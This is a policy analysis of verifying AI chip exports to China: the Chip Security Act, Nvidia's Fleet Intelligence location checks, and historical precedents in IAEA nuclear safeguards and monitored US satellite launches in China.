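If all 20,000 H200s delivered by mid-August had been verified, and China's only other new chips that year were 800,000 from Huawei, the verified chips would have made up 2.4% of the year's additions. If Beijing had let in 200,000, the share would have been 20%. That is the share in the earlier example of a shrinking install base, where one year's sales fell to 1.3% of the stock after three years. If their share shrank at the same rate, the 20,000 chips would make up about 0.16% of the stock after three years.

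These are rough illustrations. They combine imports in 2026 with an estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 and leave out other Chinese manufacturers and smuggled chips. If Huawei made only 200,000 chips, the 20,000 H200s would have been about 9% of the combined total.

The main obstacle was Chinese import policy, which American licence terms cannot change. Beijing held down H200 imports, reportedly to protect its own chipmakers, even though the chips came with no tracking requirement. A chip with compulsory verification would face the same policy, as well as the security objections Chinese officials raised about the H20. Supporters of early sales would therefore need Beijing to agree on how many chips it would admit, perhaps in return for shared control over the checks.

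If Beijing admitted all 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stock, they would make up about 43% of the additions in the same calculation. But the chips have already left the United States without verification terms, so Washington would probably need the cooperation of their owners or of Beijing to add such terms.

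## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location checks

Under the H200 licences, American officials had no reliable way to tell where a chip went after delivery. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad, and Nvidia had begun to require them of some overseas customers. These checks are mainly meant to stop smuggling to China. The tools and trained staff could later help verify compliance with a treaty, but for now the evidence goes to an American company and the American government.

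### What the bill would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 as S. 1705 and H.R. 3447. The original House text, *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip before export. Later drafts are looser. A marked-up copy from the House Rules Committee shows that by July 2025 the drafters had changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which left more room for checks outside the chip. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a much longer version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

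Under the June version, every covered chip that leaves the United States would need a mechanism that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". That term includes any country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement would cover advanced AI data centre processors already under export controls, and close equivalents. It would not cover ordinary central processors, most network switch chips or any chip inside the United States.

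Despite the bill's title, the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. Commerce could accept any of these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements accounting for all the chips, from an American company or another party that Commerce trusts, as long as an American company keeps control of the chips
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server
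- any other method that Commerce considers reliable enough

Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. Its choice would affect how useful the system is for a treaty, because audits also work on Huawei's chips, whereas timing checks work only on chips that can sign their replies.

A location check suits chips sold to Malaysia better than chips sold to China. An H200 that a Chinese company imports under licence is already in a destination of concern, and the check would probably miss a resale within the same city.

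If President Trump signed the June version into law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would face these deadlines:

| Deadline | Commerce's task |
|---|---|
| Late July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| Late September 2027 | Publish a draft rule |
| End of 2027 | Issue the final rule and start requiring mechanisms |
| End of 2028, then yearly until 2031 | Assess whether chips need stronger mechanisms |
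| Two years after each assessment | Require any stronger mechanisms it has chosen |

Commerce would send its reports to three congressional committees. The reports would be unclassified but could have a classified annex. The final rule could also require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern, or when there are signs of tampering. This is weaker than the original bill, which would have required licence holders to report credible evidence of diversion.

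The amendment would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user. The department could demand the information it needs from anyone involved, from the chip's designer to the firm that guards the data centre. Avellar, Grunewald and Marsh all wanted a registry like this, and the amendment would put it under US control.

Huizenga's amendment does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. But it does not forbid Commerce to impose such features under other powers. In its yearly assessments, Commerce would also consider ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which a wary official in Beijing could take to include remote shutdown.

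One provision of the Chip Security Act comes close to the idea of a conditional sale. It would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress whether chips with security mechanisms should qualify for looser rules on which countries can receive them. Commerce could in theory recommend looser rules for China, but the politics of the bill make that unlikely.

### The defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might fail alone. In July 2026, reports emerged that the Senate would add the Chip Security Act and two other bills aimed at China to its defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*).

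On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill. They expected to release the final text within days, so its details may differ from Huizenga's version. Both chambers still had to pass it.

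The other two bills would reduce trade with China. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

In July, Liu Chang, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, objected to the package as a whole without singling out location tracking. Liu rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the defence bill and accused the United States of turning trade and technology into weapons. But the June amendment gives Beijing a reason to see chip verification as part of a military contest, because it would also require yearly Pentagon reports on how China's missile force uses AI and exploits access to American chips.

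### Whether the checks would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

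Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has given an account of those discussions. But less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced location checks for some of its own customers, which makes Foster's account more credible. The association may still be right about other companies. Nvidia might be able to locate its newest chips while a smaller designer cannot, and a method that works for one company's customers could fail too often across the industry.

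The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law doubts that the checks would be reliable even if companies could build them. It argues that a device can easily report a false location, and that timing methods are complex and often cannot pinpoint a chip. BIS might also struggle to interpret accurate data without more context.

False alarms could add to that burden. If BIS checked 100,000 chips once a day, and chips that had not been diverted failed one check in every 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day. Officials could easily overlook a real diversion among them. In IAPS's trials, the strictest timing test seemed likely to fail undiverted chips far more often than once in 1,000 checks.

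Huizenga's amendment deals with some of these problems. It would give companies reasonable time to recheck or repair a mechanism before reporting a failure. Commerce would have to consult security specialists, study whether stronger mechanisms add vulnerabilities or slow the chips, and prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks. Commerce could also use audits where timing does not work well.

Exact locations matter less for stopping smuggling, because officials mainly need to know which country a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, said around the time of the Senate Banking Committee's 3 December hearing, *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, that she wanted exported chips tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the hearing's only witness, also spoke about where chips go rather than what they compute, acknowledging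 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Others think the bill demands too little. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger with no legal background points out that the version passed by a House committee in March called for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. The June amendment still uses the word "periodic". Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment, and the dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme support this worry. If Commerce settled for scheduled visits, its inspectors would get little practice at the surprise inspections that a treaty might need.

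### What Fleet Intelligence measures

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that BIS can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

The tool is free, and the requirement matters particularly to companies with business in Malaysia and Singapore, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia had reportedly already told cloud providers in Southeast Asia that they must join a monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

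A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's code page, the agent records the chips' power use, temperature, memory and level of activity, along with the server's network traffic and software. It sends this information to Nvidia's cloud service, where, according to TechSpot, operators can see all their chips and their physical locations on a dashboard.

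Two further checks make it harder to lie about the chips. First, Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares a chip's signed report with the values that genuine hardware and firmware should produce, which Nvidia describes as a check on the chip's integrity. Second, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data from the server and the delay in its communications to judge whether the chips are where they should be. The article says the system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

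Some of the readings could help enforce a limit on training, because thousands of chips that stay busy for weeks and constantly exchange data are probably training a model. But the agent runs on a server that the customer controls, and the chip's signature may not protect every reading the agent sends. Treaty inspectors would therefore need to check the readings against their own off-chip sensors.

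### Whether the checks reach China

The requirement probably has little effect in mainland China, because Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 there. The chip's best-known Chinese buyers, such as ByteDance and Tencent, are also large internet companies rather than neoclouds. A Chinese neocloud would fit the description of a non-US provider, but IANS's account of the announcement does not mention mainland buyers.

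The H200 also lacks attestation, the software's strongest check. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips such as the H200, but attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. Nvidia may be able to change that, since Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location check already works on the H100, another Hopper chip.

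The AI Overwatch Act would make the gap harder to close. It would keep Blackwell chips, which support attestation, out of China, while Washington could still license the H200, which lacks it. As in the flexHEG scenario, most practice with verified chips would take place outside China.

Chinese buyers might also be wary of how quickly Nvidia's terms changed. In December 2025 Nvidia described the software as an optional service and stressed that its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Less than a year later, it made the service compulsory for a group of customers. It didn't have to add anything to the chips to do this, so its statement about the hardware can still be true. But a Chinese company that accepted optional monitoring would have reason to expect it to become compulsory.

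### Who controls the evidence

Several parties handle the evidence as it moves from the chip to BIS. A Chinese or international body could take part more easily at some of these steps than at others.

| Step | Who controls it now | Could a Chinese or joint body take part? |
|---|---|---|
| The chip signs a report | Nvidia, which designs the chip and its firmware | It could check signatures, but would have to trust Nvidia's keys |
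| A program on the server collects readings | The customer runs it and Nvidia maintains it | Yes, because anyone can inspect the code |
| The service measures delays to estimate location | Nvidia | Yes, with its own timing servers in China |
| The service compares the report with approved firmware | Nvidia | In part, because it could run its own service but would need Nvidia's reference values |
| A database stores the results | Nvidia, with access for the customer | Yes, if the customer sent it a copy |
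| Officials audit the results | BIS | Not without a new agreement |

Adding a second recipient for the data is technically the simplest change. Nvidia's agent can share its readings with other programs through a local connection, so a Chinese data centre could send them to a joint commission without first sending them to Nvidia. The commission would still need Nvidia's help to confirm that the chips and firmware were genuine.

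The June amendment does not specify who must carry out audits or run the trusted timing servers, so a future Commerce Secretary might accept a joint team for either job. The option of periodic statements is less promising because it requires an American company to control the chips, which rules out an ordinary Chinese data centre. The amendment does not provide for sharing Commerce's records with another government.

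Beijing is also unlikely to see Nvidia as a neutral party. The company's board reinstated Huang on 23 November after senior US officials gave it confidence that his return posed no national security risk. According to IANS, Nvidia is adding a vice president for intelligence and national security work, who will report to Huang. It has also created a board committee on national security and export controls. These steps may reassure Washington that Nvidia will enforce American rules, but they may also convince Chinese officials that the US government could obtain evidence Nvidia holds.

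### Why officials might refuse to share

American officials will have more reason to keep China out of this system the more useful it is against smuggling. The Commerce Department's record could show the location and user of every covered American chip abroad. If Beijing saw it, smugglers linked to the Chinese state could learn which sites inspectors watch closely and which they neglect.

The assessments of stronger mechanisms would be even more sensitive. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. It would also look for better ways to identify and monitor the middlemen who smuggle chips. Chinese experts would want to know a method's weaknesses before relying on it in a treaty, but the same information would help people evade American export controls.

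A treaty might not remove this conflict. Washington might keep export controls on China for military reasons even if both governments agreed to limit training. Some BIS staff would then be investigating Chinese smugglers while others shared tools with Chinese inspectors. Congress might also resist giving up powers it created to stay ahead of China, and the agency's leaders might not want to lose the staff and budget that came with those powers.

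When talks began, American officials would also have years of experience running checks in third countries, while few Chinese operators or inspectors would have used the system at all. American negotiators would naturally propose the methods they knew. Their Chinese counterparts would have little experience with which to judge a system that the United States had designed to catch Chinese buyers.

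### What a joint body could take over

A joint body would need methods that work, but not most of those secrets, and the United States could share the methods without giving up its own enforcement system. After several years of checks, officials should know how often chips fail when no one has cheated, how long repairs take and what a faked location looks like. Those results would be useful whoever ran the next system. Some might already be public, because Commerce's reports to Congress would be unclassified apart from any classified annex.

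Auditors who had learned to spot dummy servers could work for a joint commission, and Chinese inspectors could train with them. China could also apply the same procedures to Huawei's chips, using its own software and keys.

A joint body could therefore adopt the agent's code, the timing procedure, the audit routines and the error statistics with modest changes. Commerce could also give it the records of chips lawfully sold to China without disclosing where other countries keep theirs. Chinese engineers would want to review the code first, and inspectors would also need to learn how to recognise a forbidden training run.

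Other parts would need replacing. A joint body could not rely on a cloud service that Nvidia alone controls, or on timing servers that only Americans run. Both governments would have to approve firmware updates and the list of values that count as genuine. Chips already in use would be harder to deal with, because their signing keys depend on Nvidia's original manufacturing. For those chips, the body would have to trust Nvidia's keys or use off-chip checks as well.

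This reply to the gatekeeping objection is stronger on sharing methods than on sharing control. Governments often share technical procedures, but the June amendment gives American officials no reason to share the keys, the records or the power to decide what counts as a violation. The reply also offers only limited support for early sales to China, because most of the practical knowledge would come from chips in other countries, and Washington could gain it without selling chips to China.

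When Commerce writes its rule in 2027, it could make a later handover easier by publishing the format of the results, allowing customers to send them to a second recipient, and accepting timing servers run by more than one country. The June amendment would require public consultation on the rule, so supporters of a treaty could ask for these features before companies build their systems around BIS alone.

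## Atoms for Peace and the transfer of American safeguards to an international agency

The United States has handed this kind of control to an international body before. In the 1950s it supplied other countries with nuclear reactors and fuel on condition that American inspectors could check their use. During the 1960s it passed many of those inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 1970 a treaty gave the agency the job of inspecting every member country that did not already have nuclear weapons. This precedent supports the argument for early chip sales, but the buyers were mostly allies or non-aligned countries, and the process took nearly two decades.

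### American reactors under American inspection

The agency grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and worked there from 1957 to 1981, describes the failure of the original plan in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Governments were to make nuclear material available to the agency, which would supply it for peaceful uses. The United States offered 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that fuels most reactors and some bombs. The Soviet Union offered 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Almost none of it reached the agency in Vienna, because buyers found it quicker and no more expensive to deal directly with a supplier.

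Washington preferred direct deals too, because they let the US government choose its partners with congressional oversight and because the IAEA did not yet have an effective inspection system. According to the IAEA, the United States had agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. These agreements required safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections to check that nobody used supplied material for weapons, which the United States at first carried out itself.

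The direct deals initially weakened the agency. Fischer wrote in the agency's bulletin that it had "nothing to safeguard" in 1957 and for several years afterwards. The worst setback came in 1958, when the United States agreed to rely on inspections by Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European countries. The IAEA's American director general, Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower, but the president cared more about strengthening Western Europe and tying West Germany to it. Euratom's role kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. The Soviet Union therefore could not use the IAEA to monitor West Germany, so it had little reason to support the agency.

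### The agency's first rules

India and the Soviet Union opposed the agency's safeguards from the start. In June 1958 its governing board voted 17 to 6 against an Indian proposal to postpone setting up a safeguards division. The board then spent 25 meetings on whether to hire the division's first staff.

Japan and Canada broke the deadlock by asking the agency to safeguard three tonnes of natural uranium that Canada had supplied for a Japanese research reactor. The board approved rules for that one case in January 1959. Two years later it adopted general rules for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat.

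The inspectors had limited powers. They had to give at least a week's notice of a normal visit, and a government could reject individual inspectors or have its own officials accompany them. Fischer recalls that many governments were taken aback by the idea of foreigners inspecting their most advanced research and industry. The United States made inspections a little easier to accept by inviting the agency into four of its own reactors, where inspectors could test their procedures on different designs.

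In February 1963 the board extended the rules to reactors of any size, with no votes against. India did not object this time. Fischer suggests this may have been because Canada and the United States were selling India power reactors, which the agency could safeguard under the extended rules.

The Soviet Union switched to supporting safeguards in June. Its representative told a startled board that Moscow had always considered them the agency's most important task. With both superpowers in favour, the board approved a fuller set of rules in 1965. In 1966 it extended the rules to plants that reprocess used fuel, and in 1968 to plants that make new fuel.

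### How Japan's inspections changed hands

The Kennedy administration debated whether to persuade or force its nuclear customers to accept IAEA inspectors, and generally preferred persuasion. According to Fischer, every customer except Japan objected strenuously at first, because they were on friendly terms with the American inspectors and feared that the IAEA would send people from hostile countries. But many of the agreements were due for amendment and the customers still needed American supplies, so Washington could insist.

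Japan itself had proposed the change in 1958. The three-party agreement of September 1963 covered all American-supplied nuclear plants and fuel in Japan, including two large reactors and 11 smaller reactors and test facilities. *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963), available in full in "The World and Japan" Database, notes that the American and Japanese governments had already recognised in an earlier agreement that the agency should take over as soon as practicable.

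Several of its terms have counterparts in a possible handover of chip verification.

| Term of the 1963 agreement | Possible equivalent for chips |
|---|---|
| American inspection rights lapse for everything on the agency's inventory | American officials give up separate access to the chips' reports |
| The agency keeps the inventory and sends it to both governments every three months | A joint body keeps the chip registry |
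| The agency may review the design of equipment | The joint body may examine hardware and firmware |
| The agency needs a government's consent to share information about that country | Location and usage records stay with the joint body |
| New inspection rules apply only if the parties agree | Neither government can change the checks alone |

The agreement suspended American rights only while an item remained on the inventory, and any party could withdraw with six months' notice. If Japan broke the rules and failed to correct the problem, the agency could call on the United States to demand the return of what it had supplied. Washington therefore took little risk in trying the arrangement. A chip agreement could copy these terms, but Chinese officials might not trust a handover that the United States could reverse.

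The agreement also placed some obligations on the seller. If the United States received plutonium made in the Japanese reactors, it could not use the plutonium for military purposes, and agency inspectors could check it or an equivalent amount in the United States.

The agreement initially ran for four years. The agency later published a protocol extending it, which the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963) lists under February 1968. Other countries had followed by then, and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard in the mid-1960s that the United States and six other nations had amended their agreements in a single year to permit the transfer. Britain also transferred its inspections in Japan to the agency, under an agreement published in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1968).

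### From separate deals to a treaty

By the end of June 1964, the agency had safeguards agreements with 11 countries, covering 36 reactors. Six years later its board had approved agreements with 32 countries, covering 78 reactors and four other plants. The safeguards budget grew from $354,000 in 1965 to about $1.3 million in 1970.

The agency also gained practical experience. In 1967 it sent ten inspectors to a reprocessing plant in New York State to test whether they could account for all the nuclear material in ten tonnes of used fuel. They accounted for more than 99.7% of it. The agency held its first training course for inspectors two years later.

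Meanwhile the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on nearly all their nuclear material, whoever had supplied it. Those that had ratified the treaty before it took effect had to start negotiating the details of these safeguards within 180 days and finish within another 18 months.

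A committee with delegates from 48 countries drew up a model agreement between June 1970 and March 1971. The agency's staff had given governments a first draft adapted from the existing rules, but the committee's version was quite different. The new rules covered nuclear material as it moved through a country's whole industry, rather than individual plants and shipments, and limited routine inspections to agreed points inside each plant. Each government had to keep its own accounts of this material, which the agency could check with independent measurements. Once a country accepted the new safeguards, it no longer needed the old ones, and the agency suspended them with the supplier's consent.

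Even friendly countries took years to join the treaty. Japan and the Euratom members without nuclear weapons refused to ratify it until they knew exactly what inspections they would face, and Japan also insisted on terms as good as Euratom's. The new safeguards took effect in both places in 1977, more than 19 years after the United States and Japan signed their 1958 nuclear agreement.

### India's objections and its 1974 test

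India argued that safeguards were discriminatory because they would apply to countries that bought nuclear technology but not to those that already had nuclear weapons. India had a point, because the agency's early rules exempted the nuclear powers and, in practice, their European allies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made this division permanent. Britain and the United States offered to open their civilian plants to inspection to soften the complaint, but the agency could never afford to inspect more than a few.

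India did not join the treaty. On 18 May 1974 it set off an underground nuclear explosion at Pokharan, in Rajasthan, using plutonium from a reactor called CIRUS. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful research, but the agency did not inspect it. India called the test a peaceful explosion that might have uses in mining and moving earth, and denied breaking any agreement, but Canada disagreed.

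India's nuclear test is better evidence against relying on promises than against supplying technology early under inspection. CIRUS was supplied on a promise of peaceful use. Inspectors there might have noticed that plutonium was missing, although they could not have physically stopped India from taking it. An H200 sold under the January 2026 rule is similar to CIRUS because the rule depends mainly on the buyer's promises after delivery.

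The dispute also showed that existing safeguards agreements banned any military use but did not mention explosions for peaceful purposes. From 1975 the agency required countries outside the treaty to rule out nuclear explosives of any kind. Chip sales could run into a similar problem, because a licence that forbids only military use would allow a civilian company to train a model larger than a later treaty permits.

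### New conditions on old contracts

After the test, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to bring together the main exporters of nuclear technology. About 15 governments met in London in 1975 as the Nuclear Suppliers' Group, and in 1977 they published common export rules. Exporters would require IAEA safeguards on plants built with transferred technology and would be cautious about selling equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel. Buyers resented the closed meetings. At a treaty conference in 1980, many developing countries complained that the rules conflicted with their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

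The US Congress went further with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. As a rule, a country without nuclear weapons could buy American nuclear goods only if it accepted IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including material it had obtained elsewhere. It also needed American permission to reprocess any fuel used in American equipment. The US government therefore had to try to renegotiate nearly all its existing agreements.

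The effects were greatest at the Tarapur power station near Mumbai, which American companies had built and which depended on American enriched uranium. India already allowed inspections at the station but refused to meet the new law's requirement that it open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The United States eventually stopped supplying the fuel, and the two governments agreed in 1982 that France would supply it instead.

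Yugoslavia had expected more protection because the IAEA was, on paper, the supplier of its American-made reactor at Krško. When Washington demanded new terms, a delegation of Yugoslav ministers and ambassadors went to the agency and angrily denounced the terms. The agency's head appealed to Vice-President Walter Mondale, without success. The contract named the IAEA as supplier but did not give it control over the supply.

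The episode supports the fear that a supplier will add conditions after a sale. A Chinese company that bought verified chips might worry that Congress would later demand checks on its Huawei chips too before allowing replacements or firmware updates. A treaty could protect buyers by requiring both governments to approve any new condition, but chips sold before the treaty would not have that protection.

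### Whether early supply made the treaty possible

American supply alone did not produce international inspection. The United States had agreements with 42 countries by 1959, but the agency remained weak until the superpowers began to cooperate. Fischer thinks the Soviet Union began to cooperate mainly because it feared West Germany's emerging nuclear programme. Its relations with the United States had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and it may have regretted helping China develop a bomb. None of these reasons depended on how good American inspections in Japan were.

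Some of the transfer would probably have happened without Soviet cooperation. Japan asked for it five years before Soviet policy changed, and the board had already extended the rules to large reactors. But a treaty covering nearly all nuclear material needed both superpowers. They agreed on the treaty's main terms and then pressed together for strict inspections.

Early supply contributed more to putting the Non-Proliferation Treaty into practice. The agency already had trained staff and had tested its methods at dozens of sites, which helped it negotiate a model agreement quickly. In 1968 it had used the older rules to cover Mexico's entire nuclear programme under a Latin American treaty. Without this experience, inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably have started later and worked less well at first.

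Being a supplier also gave the United States bargaining power. Countries that objected to IAEA inspectors in the 1960s accepted them partly because they needed American fuel. Yet exports had helped to create the danger, as CIRUS showed. American officials didn't plan this outcome, since they initially saw the agency's safeguards as a temporary measure until the superpowers agreed on disarmament.

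### Writers who compare chips with nuclear supply

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain for AI modeled on Atoms for Peace. The United States and its allies would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and deny chips to countries that refuse to follow the rules. Harvard's JOLT Digest endorses the plan as a way to turn countries' dependence on American and allied technology into cooperation.

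*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a plan closer to the path from export control to a treaty. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. The plan would start with a chip registry, then add random audits and functions built into the chips, and finally use them to support the agency's own inspections.

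Both plans make access to chips a reward for accepting international rules. If Washington sold chips to China before such rules existed, it would give away some of that reward in advance. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country leave the agreement and keep the computing power it had received.

Belfield argues that chips suit this approach even better than nuclear goods, because fewer companies make them. Each export-controlled nuclear-related good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This gives the United States and its allies considerable power over most buyers, but less over China, which has Huawei and is trying to replace foreign chips. Competition has weakened American influence in nuclear trade too. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) says that Washington has less negotiating leverage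 when other suppliers are less strict about safeguards.

Chips also differ from reactors in that they keep working without further deliveries, unless the maker has built in a licence that expires. A reactor needs fresh fuel, so its supplier can keep asking for inspections after the sale. A buyer of chips might still want repairs, security updates and newer chips, but a government determined to break a treaty could do without them for a while.

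### What inspectors can measure

O'Keefe acknowledges that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nuclear inspections took decades to develop. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse add that AI inspections would be harder to time. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb, and visit often enough to catch the attempt, but nobody can predict as reliably how much computing a dangerous AI model will need.

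A French-built reactor in Iraq shows how the nuclear calculation worked. The agency's advisers estimated that a country making its first bomb would need about 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. By 1981 France had delivered 12.3 kg. The agency inspected the reactor twice a year and planned to inspect it every two weeks once France had delivered 25 kg. Fischer criticises the agency for counting the material at each reactor separately, because Iraq could have combined its French fuel with uranium from a Soviet-supplied reactor. Chip inspectors would face the same problem if a developer divided a training run among several sites.

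Another advantage of measuring uranium is that inspectors can weigh it and test a sample with their own instruments, whoever supplied it. The United States could therefore hand over inspections in Japan in 1963 without asking anyone to trust a secret American key. A joint body relying on a chip's signed report would have to trust such a key. Off-chip sensors would be closer to the nuclear model.

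Both systems struggle with things the supplier did not sell. Pakistan's Karachi power station originally used Canadian fuel, so the agency knew how much uranium went in. When Pakistan began making its own fuel, it at first refused extra checks that its agreement did not mention. In 1981 the agency's head reported that inspectors could no longer rule out cheating there, or at a similar reactor in India, until both governments accepted more checks. Chinese-made chips would cause the same difficulty for a system based on American sales records. Undeclared sites are an even harder problem. Iraq carried out important parts of its secret weapons programme hidden behind a high earth bank at the research centre that IAEA inspectors were visiting.

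### The missing rival

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that the United States was not supplying its main rival. The Soviet Union helped design a treaty that mostly required other countries to accept inspections. It did not let IAEA inspectors into any of its own nuclear plants until a 1985 agreement, and China followed in 1989, with both countries choosing which plants to offer. A US-China treaty limiting AI training would require each government to accept inspections of its own most important data centres, and neither superpower agreed to anything comparable in the 1960s.

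The nuclear arrangement also had the advantage that reactors run for decades, so many of those sold under American inspection were still working when the treaty's safeguards began. If chips last only about four years, nearly five generations would have passed between the 1958 agreement with Japan and the start of Japan's treaty safeguards in 1977.

The Japanese case shows that a seller can give up sole control of inspections when the buyer wants the change and a trusted body can take over. The United States could write a similar commitment into chip sales now, with a date or event that would trigger the handover. But Japan was an ally that had asked for international inspectors, whereas China has not asked for any and no joint body yet exists to send them. American monitors worked at Chinese satellite launches in the 1990s, but they answered to the US government.

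## Monitored satellite launches and laboratory exchanges with China in the 1990s

Those monitors guarded American-made satellites while Chinese crews prepared to launch them, and the US government ran the checks at the launch sites. In the same decade, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear material and verifying arms control agreements. The two sides agreed on the aims of this exchange, and each supplied part of the equipment. Congress investigated both arrangements in 1998 and 1999, and only part of the laboratory exchange continued afterward.

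### What China accepted at its launch sites

When the Reagan administration decided to let China launch American satellites, it promised Congress an agreement to protect the technology inside them. The two governments signed one in December 1988 and a new version in February 1993. In the 1988 text, the *Memorandum of Agreement on Satellite Technology Safeguards*, China declared that it had no intention of using the launches to obtain unauthorised know-how. It also accepted strict terms on its own soil:

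- Americans trained in US government security procedures controlled access to the satellite and its documents day and night, and escorted any Chinese visitors.
- American officials could watch the rooms that held the equipment by closed-circuit television, even after the satellite was on top of the Chinese rocket.
- An American aircraft delivered the satellite, and Chinese customs officers could read the flight manifest but not inspect the cargo.
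- If a launch failed, Americans could join the search for debris, and China had to return whatever its own people found without examining or photographing it.

These were large concessions, because the main launch centre, at Xichang, lies inside a Chinese military base. Chinese engineers received only the information they needed to attach and launch the satellite, such as its weight and centre of gravity. The Americans promised to obey Chinese law and not to do anything that would lead to the transfer of Chinese rocket technology. The US government could suspend or revoke the export licence if it found clear evidence of a violation.

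China had a commercial reason to accept the monitors, because refusing them would have lost it paying customers. Its launch company put its first foreign satellite into orbit in April 1990 and went on to win more business, especially from American firms. In a chip sale, however, China is the buyer, and it can turn to Huawei if it dislikes the terms.

The launch business also gave Washington leverage over other matters. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that in August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions that blocked the sale of at least seven satellites to China. American officials expected the sanctions to cost the United States $400 million to $500 million a year in exports. A Chinese buyer of verified chips could likewise follow every verification term and still lose access because of an unrelated dispute.

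### What the monitors did

The monitors came from the US Defense Department, which borrowed most of them from the Air Force. They attended technical meetings between American and Chinese engineers, checked that the satellite maker followed its security plan, and kept a daily log. The satellite maker paid the monitors' expenses and hired the private guards, who therefore answered to a company that wanted to launch on time. A manager at the satellite maker Loral told one monitor that security was ninth on a list of priorities.

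Usually only one or two monitors were present at a time, although a 1993 Air Force order called for two to four. Two monitors each working 60 hours a week could cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours, so security depended heavily on the guards. Monitors complained that some guards slept on duty or arrived drunk. One monitor tested the guards by breaking into the satellite building and reached the security supervisor unnoticed. In January 1996, another monitor found 23 unescorted Chinese workers near a satellite.

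Staffing made the checks less consistent. Monitors took a three-day course, and as many as five rotated through a single launch campaign of five to eight weeks. One replacement changed security arrangements that an earlier monitor had approved. Chip inspectors on short postings could also apply the rules inconsistently, and Chinese operators might not know whose interpretation to follow.

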